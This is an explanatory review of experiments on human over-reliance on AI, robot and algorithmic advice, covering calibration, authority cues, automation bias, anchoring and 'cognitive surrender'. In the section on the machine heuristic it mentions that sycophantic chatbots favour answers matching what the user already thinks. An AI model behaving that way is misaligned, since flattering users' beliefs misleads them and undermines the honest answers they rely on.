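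In the first set of experiments, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Because the researchers chose questions across the whole range of the models' internal confidence, the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right.

One measure of how well readers could tell right answers from wrong ones was how often they gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 50 percent. The models' internal confidence scored 75 to 78 percent on this measure, but the readers' estimates scored only 59 to 60 percent. The explanations therefore did not convey useful information about errors that the models' internal probabilities contained.

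The other measure was *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Here, the reader's confidence is in the model's answer. The researchers grouped answers by confidence level and calculated:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{\text{answers in group } m}{\text{all answers}} \times \left|\text{average confidence}_m - \text{share correct}_m\right|$$

Suppose a reader gives ten answers a 90 percent chance of being right, and six of them are. She gives ten others a 50 percent chance, and five are right. Her estimate is off by 0.30 for the first group and by zero for the second, so her calibration error is the average, 0.15. In the experiments, readers had much larger calibration errors than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

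Steyvers and colleagues then tested the effects of stated confidence and length separately. Another 179 people saw answers in nine versions, which combined three levels of confidence with three lengths. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest versions, about nine words long, gave no reason and stated only that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. The answer to each question stayed the same, but different people saw it worded differently.

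Readers gave higher estimates when the model's answer expressed more confidence and when its explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them spot errors. On the same measure, where chance is 50 percent, readers scored 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with the briefest version, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference.

Readers trusted longer versions more partly because those versions gave reasons. The briefest version gave none, so readers could sensibly put more trust in a short explanation that gave one. The further rise in trust from short to long explanations is harder to justify, since the extra detail did not help readers judge the answers.

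The researchers also estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence by analysing only the responses where it happened to match, such as when a participant had read "I am not sure" above an answer with a low internal probability. In these cases, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers linked wording to confidence afterwards by selecting responses, although UC Irvine (2025) describes the two as linked during the experiment. No participant used a chatbot that consistently expressed doubt when its internal confidence was low, and developers would have to train a model to do this.

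Better judgements of the model did not lead to better answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the same option as the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. Someone who knows that option A is doubtful still doesn't know which of the others is correct. An expression of doubt would be more useful to the man with the cold, because he could then call a pharmacist.

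Steyvers and colleagues do not mention warning participants about the models' accuracy, although asking people how likely an answer is to be right already suggests that some answers are wrong. Current models are far more accurate than those in the study, so readers may now overestimate them by less. A longer explanation could still make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

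In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shruthi Shekar and colleagues studied a case closer to that of the man with the cold. According to Hedrih's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (2025), the researchers collected 150 medical questions and doctors' replies from an online forum, then used GPT-3, an early language model, to write another reply to each question. They sorted the AI replies into high and low accuracy based on assessments by four physicians, then ran three experiments with 100 online participants each.

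Participants could not reliably tell AI replies from doctors' replies. They rated the high-accuracy AI replies as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors'. They also rated the low-accuracy AI replies slightly higher on average than the doctors', but the difference was not significant. Participants reported a strong tendency to follow potentially harmful advice in the low-accuracy replies.

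Participants preferred the accurate AI replies to the inaccurate ones, but they did not rate the inaccurate AI replies below those of doctors. The doctors had answered voluntarily on a forum and may not have given their best or most thorough replies, which could have made the AI look better by comparison. Participants also only reported what they would do, and did not have to act on the advice.

The experiments do not show why the inaccurate replies were convincing, because AI and doctors' replies could differ in content, tone, length and clarity all at once. The experiments also do not show what effect a warning would have had. In the third experiment, participants read that a reply came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI help, but these labels did not include a warning that the source makes mistakes.

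### Fluency in chatbot answers

The experiments on illusory truth mostly used single trivia statements, while Steyvers and colleagues varied confidence and length but not ease of reading. No experiment seems to have varied the fluency of a chatbot's answers while keeping their confidence, length and accuracy the same. A Utrecht University project will compare texts by people and language models. According to its description, no research has investigated how far processing fluency explains the effect of wording on how convincing a text is.

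Researchers could begin such an experiment with Reber and Schwarz's method, showing the same chatbot answer in black letters to some people and in pale grey to others. Because the words would be identical, differences in confidence, length or accuracy could not explain the result. A second version could use rarer words and more tangled sentences while keeping the claims and the number of words the same. Half of the answers should be wrong, and half of the participants should receive a warning beforehand. If fluency contributes to misplaced reliance, people should follow wrong answers more often when those answers are easy to read. Comparing the groups with and without a warning would show whether the warning weakens that effect.

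The effect of fluent wording could depend on what people read before it. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that a change in fluency may influence judgements more than its level does. If so, a chatbot's fluent prose might have little effect on someone who has been reading it all afternoon, but more on someone who has just read a difficult medicine leaflet.

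## The authority of experts and machines

The source of advice matters as well as its wording. The man with the cold might have ignored the same paragraph if a stranger had read it to him on a bus. An *authority cue* is a sign of competence or standing that people take as a reason to comply, such as a white coat, a job title or a uniform. It is separate from expertise, since an actor playing a doctor can wear the coat without having medical knowledge. Following a cue makes sense when most people who display it are experts, but a chatbot can write like an expert on any subject, including subjects it often gets wrong.

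In an experiment published in 1974, the psychologist Leonard Bickman had young men stop pedestrians in Brooklyn and order them to do odd things, such as pick up a paper bag or give a stranger a dime for a parking meter. The men dressed as civilians, milkmen or guards. Pedestrians obeyed the guards most often, even when the guard walked away before they could comply. Guards know no more than milkmen about who should pay for parking, so the uniform must have made the difference.

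The usual criticisms are that the experiment took place in one city, involved only small requests, and did not show why people obeyed. They may have thought the guard had a good reason, feared trouble, or found it easier to give a dime than to argue. Only the first reason is trust, so a warning that guards can be wrong would do little to change the behaviour of people who obeyed for the other two.

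### The machine heuristic and automation bias

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar introduced the term *machine heuristic* for the rule of thumb that computers are accurate and impartial. Someone who applies it assumes, without checking, that an answer from software is correct and free of personal motives. In 2019, Sundar and Jinyoung Kim reported that people who believed more strongly in this rule were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine travel agent than to a human one.

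The rule that machines are accurate and impartial works well for a pocket calculator, but much less well for a program that picks likely words. ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes contradicts only the first half of the rule. A user can accept the notice and still assume that the chatbot has no reason to favour one answer over another, although sycophantic models favour answers that match what the user already thinks.

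*Automation bias* is the habit of relying on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. It leads people to miss problems the aid doesn't report and to follow its wrong instructions despite other evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Those with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at monitoring than those without one. They made both kinds of error, even though the gauges were always right.

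A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes mainly warns people about wrong advice rather than missing information. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers a man's question about blood pressure but doesn't mention that his cold remedy contains paracetamol. He could check every sentence, find nothing wrong, and still take too much paracetamol by combining the remedy with another painkiller that contains it.

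The machine heuristic is a belief about machines, so it can lead people to trust them. Automation bias is a pattern of behaviour, and people can show it even when they distrust the machine, perhaps because they are busy. Either could contribute to algorithm appreciation, in which people sometimes give more weight to a machine's advice than to a person's.

### Advice from an algorithm that imitates convicts

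If people defer to machines because machines seem impartial, a machine should lose influence when people learn that it imitates bad examples. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) tested this in three preregistered online experiments in *Zombies in the Loop?*. They analysed answers from 1,593 people who had passed a comprehension question. About a fifth of the original sample had failed it.

Each participant imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger. In one version, a recruiter has both on a shortlist, finds the stranger more suitable, and feels an obligation to the friend. In the others, a prosecutor decides which of two suspicious firms to raid, or a health official decides who gets the next place on a kidney waiting list. An adviser then said either that favouring the friend was acceptable or that it was unacceptable. The software chose between the two at random. Participants rated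 from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they would decide for the stranger.

The experiments differed in how they described the adviser. In the first, the adviser was either an impartial person or an algorithm that imitated decisions based on impartial people's moral judgements. In the second, participants read that the basis of the algorithm's advice was unknown. In the third, the adviser was either a convicted criminal or an algorithm that imitated decisions based on convicted criminals' judgements.

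The middle column of the table shows how many points the rating for the stranger changed when the adviser called favouring the friend acceptable instead of unacceptable. In the last column, ratings below 50 count as decisions for the friend.

| Adviser | Effect of the advice (standard error) | Chose the friend when advised it was acceptable / unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | −16.03 (3.75) | 43% / 23% |
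| Algorithm imitating impartial people | −12.75 (3.52) | 34% / 20% |
| Algorithm with unknown basis | −11.01 (3.56) | 32% / 21% |
| Algorithm imitating convicts | −17.52 (3.29) | 36% / 15% |
| Convicted criminal | −1.59 (3.64) | 27% / 28% |

Participants disregarded the human convict but not the algorithm that imitated convicts, and the two effects differed by a statistically significant 15.89 points. The algorithm imitating convicts was estimated to have at least as much influence as the one imitating impartial people, although the standard errors are compatible with a loss of influence of up to about 5 points, if the samples in the two experiments were comparable.

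The comparison between the algorithm and the human convict has two weaknesses. Krügel and colleagues ran the algorithm's half of the third experiment before the convict's half, so they did not randomly assign people to one or the other. About 63 percent of the convict's group were men, compared with 40 percent of the algorithm's group. The gap was still 14.18 points after they adjusted for sex, age and several attitudes, but the groups may have differed in other ways. They also described a single convict but an algorithm that imitated several, so a participant could reasonably think that the oddities of individual convicts would partly cancel out in the algorithm.

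### Whether this is trust

According to the paper's subtitle, humans "trust" untrustworthy AI advisers, but the experiments measured reliance. Participants did not report whether they expected the algorithm to be right. Only 21 to 26 percent said they would have judged differently without the advice, although 51 to 60 percent thought most other participants would have. Most people therefore did not feel they had deferred to anyone. The advice also concerned a dilemma with no agreed answer, so the results cannot show that following it was a mistake.

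Krügel and colleagues suggest that people may have followed the advice because it relieved them of a difficult decision. The convict's advice complicates this explanation because it offered the same relief. But people may need an excuse they can respect, and having followed software is a better excuse than having followed a criminal.

*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) found clearer signs that people use advice as an excuse. In its experiment, 1,572 people played a game in pairs. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the result, then the second player did the same. They earned money only if their reports matched, and higher numbers earned more. Honest first players would have reported 3.5 on average, but the average without advice was 4.22. It rose to 4.99 after advice to be dishonest written by GPT-2, an early language model,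 but stayed at 4.22 after GPT-2's advice to be honest. If the players had been deferring to the adviser's judgement, the honest advice should have influenced them too. These players knew only that the author could be a human or an AI. Telling others that it was an AI made no significant difference.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) examined whether chatbots influence moral judgements because they give reasons. The researchers asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Participants first read advice that ChatGPT had produced in December 2022, either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Some read the full reply, including its argument, and others read only the recommendation. The researchers told participants that the advice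 came from either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor".

| Source and form of the advice | Thought pushing was right after advice in favour | Thought pushing was right after advice against |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |

Removing the argument made no significant difference, even though participants found advice with an argument more plausible. They also rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than the moral adviser's, at 2.28 compared with 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 6. Krügel and colleagues conclude that neither plausibility nor authority explains the influence of the advice. In their view, people accept any advice that gets them out of a dilemma, then find reasons for having accepted it. For example, people who followed advice that included an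 argument rated it more plausible when it came from ChatGPT than when the same words came from a moral adviser.

Authority may still have had some effect. Averaged over the two forms of advice, the recommendation changed the share of people in favour of pushing by 58 percentage points when it came from the moral adviser and by about 49 when it came from ChatGPT. By a rough calculation from the published figures, this difference is at the edge of statistical significance. Removing the argument may also have changed little because the main argument, that five lives are at stake against one, is already part of the dilemma.

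Reasons seem to matter more for questions of fact. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) had 300 people rate how true ten health claims were, before and after seeing an AI assistant's verdict. Participants thought they were testing a tool for checking health misinformation, and learned the correct answers only at the end. Half of the verdicts were wrong. When the assistant gave only a verdict of "true" or "false", between 43 and 67 percent of participants, depending on the claim, moved their ratings towards it. Adding a plausible explanation increased this share for nine of the ten claims, but adding a vague or irrelevant one made little difference.

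Participants' trust in the assistant correlated only weakly to moderately with how far they moved, and the correlation tended to be weakest when the explanations were plausible. Sergeeva and colleagues point out that someone can distrust a system and still think it made a good point.

Some people do reject a machine's moral authority. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military decisions, one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer". Nobody who had a robot adviser described following it blindly. But people's own accounts are weak evidence, because most participants in the 2022 experiments believed the advice hadn't changed their judgement.

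### Robots that had made mistakes

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it fail. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a meeting room, and half of them saw it perform badly on the way. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes it going into the wrong room and driving around in circles. Smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door the volunteers had come in through, and all 26 followed it.

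The main experiment tested the effect of seeing the robot make errors, not of hearing a warning. An experimenter did tell several volunteers in the wider project that the robot had broken down, and Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that people still followed it. That statement is closer to a warning, but it concerned the robot's ability to move, not its ability to find the way out. In another small test, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

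The researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. Like Bickman's uniform, the words on its side indicated a role without proving any competence. But the volunteers could also see smoke in the hallway they had used, which was a good reason to leave by another route. To measure the robot's influence, researchers would need to know where people go when they see the same smoke but no robot. The sample was also small. All 13 people who had seen the robot fail then followed it, but as many as one person in five might refuse in a larger group.

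Volunteers may also have trusted the experimenters to keep them safe. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* cites a study in which people followed a robot partly because they were enthusiastic about being in an experiment. Wagner, who co-authored the 2016 experiment, cautions in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that researchers cannot assume laboratory results show how people react in a real emergency.

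Robots seem to have less authority in virtual emergencies. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) offered online participants a robot guide in two rounds of a maze. When the robot performed poorly, self-reported trust fell by 53 percent, and people who reported less trust were much less likely to use the robot. The robot's failure was more informative than a wrong turn on the way to a meeting room, because the second round repeated the same task. In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most people in a simulation ran with the crowd instead of following the robot. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd if it explained its directions.

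### Random advice from a robot that said it could be wrong

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, came closer to testing a general warning. Participants took part in a simulated drone mission with 12 targets. For each target, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Half were marked as enemies and half as civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had shown an enemy or an ally. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they had been right.

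Before the mission, the robot told each participant that it was programmed to process such images, that it could make mistakes, and that the final decisions were up to them. According to UC Merced's *Study* (2024), participants also heard that the machines had limited capabilities. The participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random and would contradict them half the time.

| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 people online |
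|---|---|---|
| Right before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

This reliance was misplaced, because participants gave up good answers for random ones. But they had no way to know this, and switching was reasonable because they believed the robot was more accurate than they were. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. The warning that the robot was fallible did not contradict that belief.

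Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty. That would have been difficult for someone unsure of her own memory. If she thinks she is right 55 percent of the time, she would expect a robot with 90 percent accuracy to agree with her on 54 percent of targets (0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1), and one that answers at random to agree on 50 percent. Over 12 targets, the difference is about half a target. People can recognize a bad adviser from frequent disagreement only if they have good reason to be confident in their own answers.

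"Trust" fits better here than in the experiments on moral advice. People who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to change their answers when it disagreed, which suggests that they were responding to its apparent competence and not simply obeying it. But they gave these ratings after the mission, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. Looking human made little difference. People changed their answers in 67.9 percent of disagreements with the human-like robot and 65.1 percent of those with a box-like machine that gave its opinions as text.

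Every participant received the warning, so the experiment does not show that it failed. Without it, they might have changed their answers even more often. The warning also came with a claim of competence, since the robot said it had been built for exactly this kind of image.

### When admitting a weakness raises trust

An adviser who admits a weakness can become more persuasive, because the admission is evidence of honesty. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a mechanic is honest. Honest mechanics mention that they earn commission on new tyres 60 percent of the time, and dishonest ones 20 percent of the time. If the mechanic mentions the commission, the customer learns of a reason to distrust his advice, but the probability that he is honest rises to 75 percent. The disclosure would not have this effect if the law required every mechanic to make it.

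Research has found several ways that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In a 2005 paper, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar. Their advisers had seen the jar up close, and some earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, their average advice rose from about $20 to about $24, and the average estimate rose from about $17 to about $18. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. A fixed notice under a chatbot's answers doesn't change the answers in this way.

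In 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure lowered people's trust in the advice but increased the pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would have implied that the adviser was biased. The pressure decreased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. Such pressure can lead people to rely on advice they don't trust, but it probably doesn't explain the behaviour of the man with the cold, who was alone and had no reason to worry about offending ChatGPT.

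Disclosure can also make a source seem more authoritative. In 2018, Sah, Prashant Malaviya and Debora Thompson reported that readers who processed a blogger's conflict-of-interest disclosure automatically could take it as a sign of expertise and trust the blogger more. Disclosure lowered readers' trust when they thought about it carefully.

Other researchers have not found that disclosure backfires. In 2013, Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters reported that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that disclosure could improve advice when advisers could avoid the conflict, because many then did so. So the effect seems to depend on what advisers can do in response and on how carefully people think about what they have heard.

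Users may similarly read an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, but the findings about expertise are harder to apply to ChatGPT's notice. A paid blogger may seem more expert because a company thought the blogger's opinion was worth buying. An admission that a chatbot makes mistakes gives users no similar reason to think it is competent.

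## Answers that are hard to set aside

People may follow a robot or a chatbot because they think it is competent, but even a number from a wheel of fortune can influence them. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which people watched a wheel that looked random but was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65.

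*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. "Judgment under Uncertainty: Heuristics and Biases" (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65, though nobody had a reason to trust the wheel. If a chatbot's answers affect people in the same way, a warning could destroy their trust in the chatbot without removing all of its influence.

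### Two accounts of anchoring

Suppose a woman has to estimate the length of the Danube after a spinner has stopped at 6,000 kilometres. On the *insufficient adjustment* account, she starts at 6,000, decides this is too long, and moves down until she reaches a figure that seems possible, such as 4,000. Someone who starts at 900 moves up and stops at 2,000. The river is about 2,850 kilometres long, so both stop too early.

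The other account is *selective retrieval*. When the woman considers whether the Danube could be 6,000 kilometres long, she looks for reasons it might be, and remembers that it passes through ten countries. She still has that fact in mind when she makes her own estimate, so a high figure seems right. This account could also apply to answers that are not numbers. When the man with the cold reads that the combination is safe, he may remember the winters when he took a decongestant and felt fine, though he was not yet taking blood-pressure tablets.

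Tests have cast doubt on both accounts. If people stop adjusting too early, hurrying them should leave their estimates even closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this prediction in four studies with 898 people and could not confirm it (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, 2025). In 2019, Adam Harris and colleagues reported failing to replicate a key result of the selective retrieval account.

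Warning people about anchoring seems to do little. In 1996, Timothy Wilson and colleagues told participants that a number in their heads could influence their answers and asked them not to let it, but it still did. Röseler and others also found in a 2022 replication project that warnings made no difference.

It is less certain how reliably a plainly random number has this effect. In *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor points out that a much larger repeat of a 2008 experiment found no effect. That experiment used incidental anchors, numbers that people see but are not asked to consider, such as the model number in a phone's name. The failed repeat therefore does not refute the experiment with the wheel. But Röseler and colleagues also found no anchoring in two of their four studies, in which people answered on a visual scale or chose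 between two options.

Some numbers that researchers call irrelevant may be informative. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges decided how much to award the victim of a serious injury. Some judges first ruled on a defendant's motion about whether the claim met a court's $75,000 minimum. They awarded $882,000 on average, while the other judges awarded $1,249,000. The $75,000 figure may have anchored the first group, or they may have inferred from the motion that the case was less serious than it looked.

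### Advice that people have heard is useless

Experiments that combine anchoring with advice come closest to showing influence without trust. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which participants made estimates and received advice that the researchers had described as useless. The participants still systematically moved their estimates towards the advice.

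People might deliberately use advice they were told is unreliable, perhaps because they doubt the researchers or think any number is better than none. Schultze and colleagues controlled for this intentional use, and people's estimates still moved toward the advice. The researchers also found that the movement they attribute to anchoring did not depend on the quality of the advice.

This suggests that the weight people give to advice has two parts, one deliberate and one due to anchoring. Suppose a judge deliberately gives good advice a weight of 0.30 and anchoring adds 0.10. She guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, sees advice of 200, and settles on 140. Even a warning that fully convinces her the advice is worthless removes only the deliberate part, so she still settles on 110.

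Researchers often use the weight of advice to measure trust. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, for example, describes how far people move towards advice as "a behavioural measure of trust". If anchoring contributes to that movement, the measure will overstate trust.

Some of the movement may still come from trust. In an earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, Schultze (2010) told judges that the advice consisted of random computer-generated numbers with no validity, yet they could not fully discount it. Schultze attributes this partly to selective retrieval and partly to judges overestimating the numbers' validity, so some judges seem to have thought the numbers were worth something despite what they had been told.

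Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, tried to separate advice taking from anchoring by presenting the same numbers as either advice or arbitrary anchors. In four experiments, people gave the anchors less weight than advice, but the anchors still affected their final estimates. How far people moved their estimates was related to their confidence only when the number was called advice, which suggests that they did not regard the anchors as information. It made no difference whether the supposed source was a person or a computer.

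Together, these experiments are good evidence that a number can influence people who have little or no trust in its source. They do not show that a paragraph from a chatbot has the same effect, and they involved estimates, not decisions about whether to take a medicine.

Anchoring may also lead people to give advice too little weight. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists it among the possible reasons, since people may anchor on their own first estimate. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, notes that studies comparing the explanations have found more support for others.

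### Suspending judgement

People who have no opinion of their own can *suspend judgement*, which means saying "I don't know" instead of following advice. This can be very useful. The man with the cold, for example, would probably have called a pharmacist if he had thought "I don't know whether this is safe". Judge-adviser experiments usually don't measure suspended judgement because they require participants to give an estimate.

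*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. They used Step 3.5 Flash, which was nearly always wrong on these questions. Newer models did better, though GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all got Monica's vehicle wrong.

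Participants had access to the AI's answers in half of the conditions. They could always decline to answer. The researchers counted "I don't know", blank responses and random typing as declining, but counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

In Study 1a, participants with access could send each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. From Study 1b onwards, they saw one of three stored replies instead. Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 were paid for accuracy. In Study 4, the AI's reply appeared automatically beside every question.

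| Study | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know": without AI / with AI | Correct: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% / 6% | not reported |
| 1b (310 people) | No | 44% / 3% | not reported |
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
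| 4 | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

With AI, people gave wrong answers in place of both "I don't know" and correct answers. Out of every 100 responses in Study 3 without payment, people without AI gave 32 that counted as "I don't know", 28 that were right and 40 that were wrong. With AI, 88 were wrong. About 30 of the roughly 47 extra errors replaced an "I don't know", and 17 replaced a right answer.

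People with access to the AI did about as well as if they had copied every reply. The researchers describe the stored replies as incorrect, but one of the three about the turtle called it green, and one of the three about the football uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* called it white with blue trim. Their answer key accepts "green" and "white". Copying every reply would therefore have produced correct answers to 6 to 11 percent of questions, and unpaid participants with AI answered 7 to 11 percent correctly.

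### What the participants knew

The published methods mention no warning that the AI was poor at these questions. Participants did not see the model's name, so they could not have looked up its record. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* says that the researchers deliberately chose questions that AI models typically get wrong, but it doesn't say what they told participants, so readers could easily conclude that participants knew about the weakness and ignored it.

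The article also combines figures from different studies when it reports that payment raised "I don't know" answers from 3 to 8 percent among people with AI. The 3 percent comes from Study 1b and the 8 percent from Study 3, where the figure without payment was 2 percent.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" "cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool", because the tool was unreliable. But participants had probably seen chatbots answer many questions about films correctly, which gave them a reason to prefer the AI's answers to their own guesses, even when a guess was right. The experiments show how much harm an unreliable tool can do to people who don't know it is unreliable.

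The confidence ratings from Study 2 support this reading. After each question, participants rated how confident they were in their answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, the average was 29.6, close to the 28 percent of questions they got right. With AI, average confidence rose to 75.9, while only 10 percent of responses were right. Participants who had AI seem to have believed they now knew the answer.

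If so, the phrase "suppresses people's willingness" in the paper's title may be misleading. A tourist who doesn't know when a museum closes will say so until she sees a sign with the opening hours. If the sign is out of date, she will confidently give the wrong time, but she is still as willing to admit ignorance as before. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their data are consistent with this, but a lower threshold alone would not explain why confidence more than doubled.

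### Paying for accuracy

Without payment, a wrong answer cost nothing, so participants had little reason to leave a question blank. In the paid conditions, they earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, the expected payment for giving it is:

$$0.10\,p - 0.10\,(1-p) = 0.20\,p - 0.10$$

Answering raises a participant's expected payment only when they are more than 50 percent sure. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 had an average confidence of 73.5. Given that confidence, answering was the right choice, and their mistake was overconfidence. They got about 17 percent of questions right and 81 percent wrong, which under the payment rule is an average loss of 38 cents over the six questions. Those without AI, whose average confidence was 37.7, would have lost about 7 cents, so both groups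 would have done better to leave every question blank.

Payment had a modest effect on how often people said "I don't know". In Study 2, where participants read the payment rule only at the start, payment made no significant difference with or without AI. In Study 3, where every question came with a reminder of the rule, payment significantly increased "I don't know" answers in both groups. In Study 4, the increase was significant only for people who saw the AI's answers. The researchers had predicted that payment would have less effect when AI was available, but none of the three studies supported this.

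Payment also made people rely less on the AI. In Study 2, paid participants asked for its answer on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for unpaid participants. In Study 3, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. In all three studies, paid participants with AI gave more right answers than unpaid ones. In Study 4, participants could not avoid seeing the AI's answer, so some of the paid ones must have rejected it. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked up answers elsewhere. If many people had, payment would probably have improved accuracy without AI too, but it did not in Studies 3 and 4.

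A few cents led some people to set the AI's answers aside, so it was possible to do so. The effect was small, but payment only gives people a stronger reason to question the AI, not evidence that it is unreliable.

### Cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, researchers at the Wharton School, use the term *cognitive surrender* for accepting AI answers with minimal scrutiny. They add a third system to the intuitive System 1 and the deliberate System 2 (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). System 3 is the thinking that an AI does outside the person's head. When people surrender in this way, the AI's output overrides both their intuition and their deliberation.

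*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. The questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem suggests a quick answer that is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which followed instructions to answer correctly on some trials and incorrectly on others. Participants did not know about these instructions, so the experiments did not test a warning either.

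Participants consulted the assistant on more than half the trials. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong, according to the abstract of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Using the assistant also raised people's confidence, even after errors. Time pressure and payment for each correct answer changed how well people did overall, but wrong answers from the assistant still reduced accuracy. Across all three experiments, people accepted faulty answers 73.2 percent of the time and overruled them 19.7 percent of the time, Ars Technica reported in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

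The problems in this test are easier to check than film trivia. Anyone told that the ball costs 10 cents can add the prices and get $1.20. Accepting a wrong answer here is therefore better evidence that someone barely checked it than accepting one about a cartoon turtle. But people also make this mistake when they work alone, so some may have checked the assistant's answer against the same faulty intuition and found that it agreed.

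Shaw and Nave treat the rise and fall in accuracy as the "behavioral signature" of surrender, but several processes could produce this pattern. One participant might copy the answer without reading the explanation, another might read the explanation carefully and miss the mistake, and a third might suspect a mistake but be too tired to look for it. All three would get the same score, but only the first clearly fits the definition of surrender. The third is closer to acquiescence.

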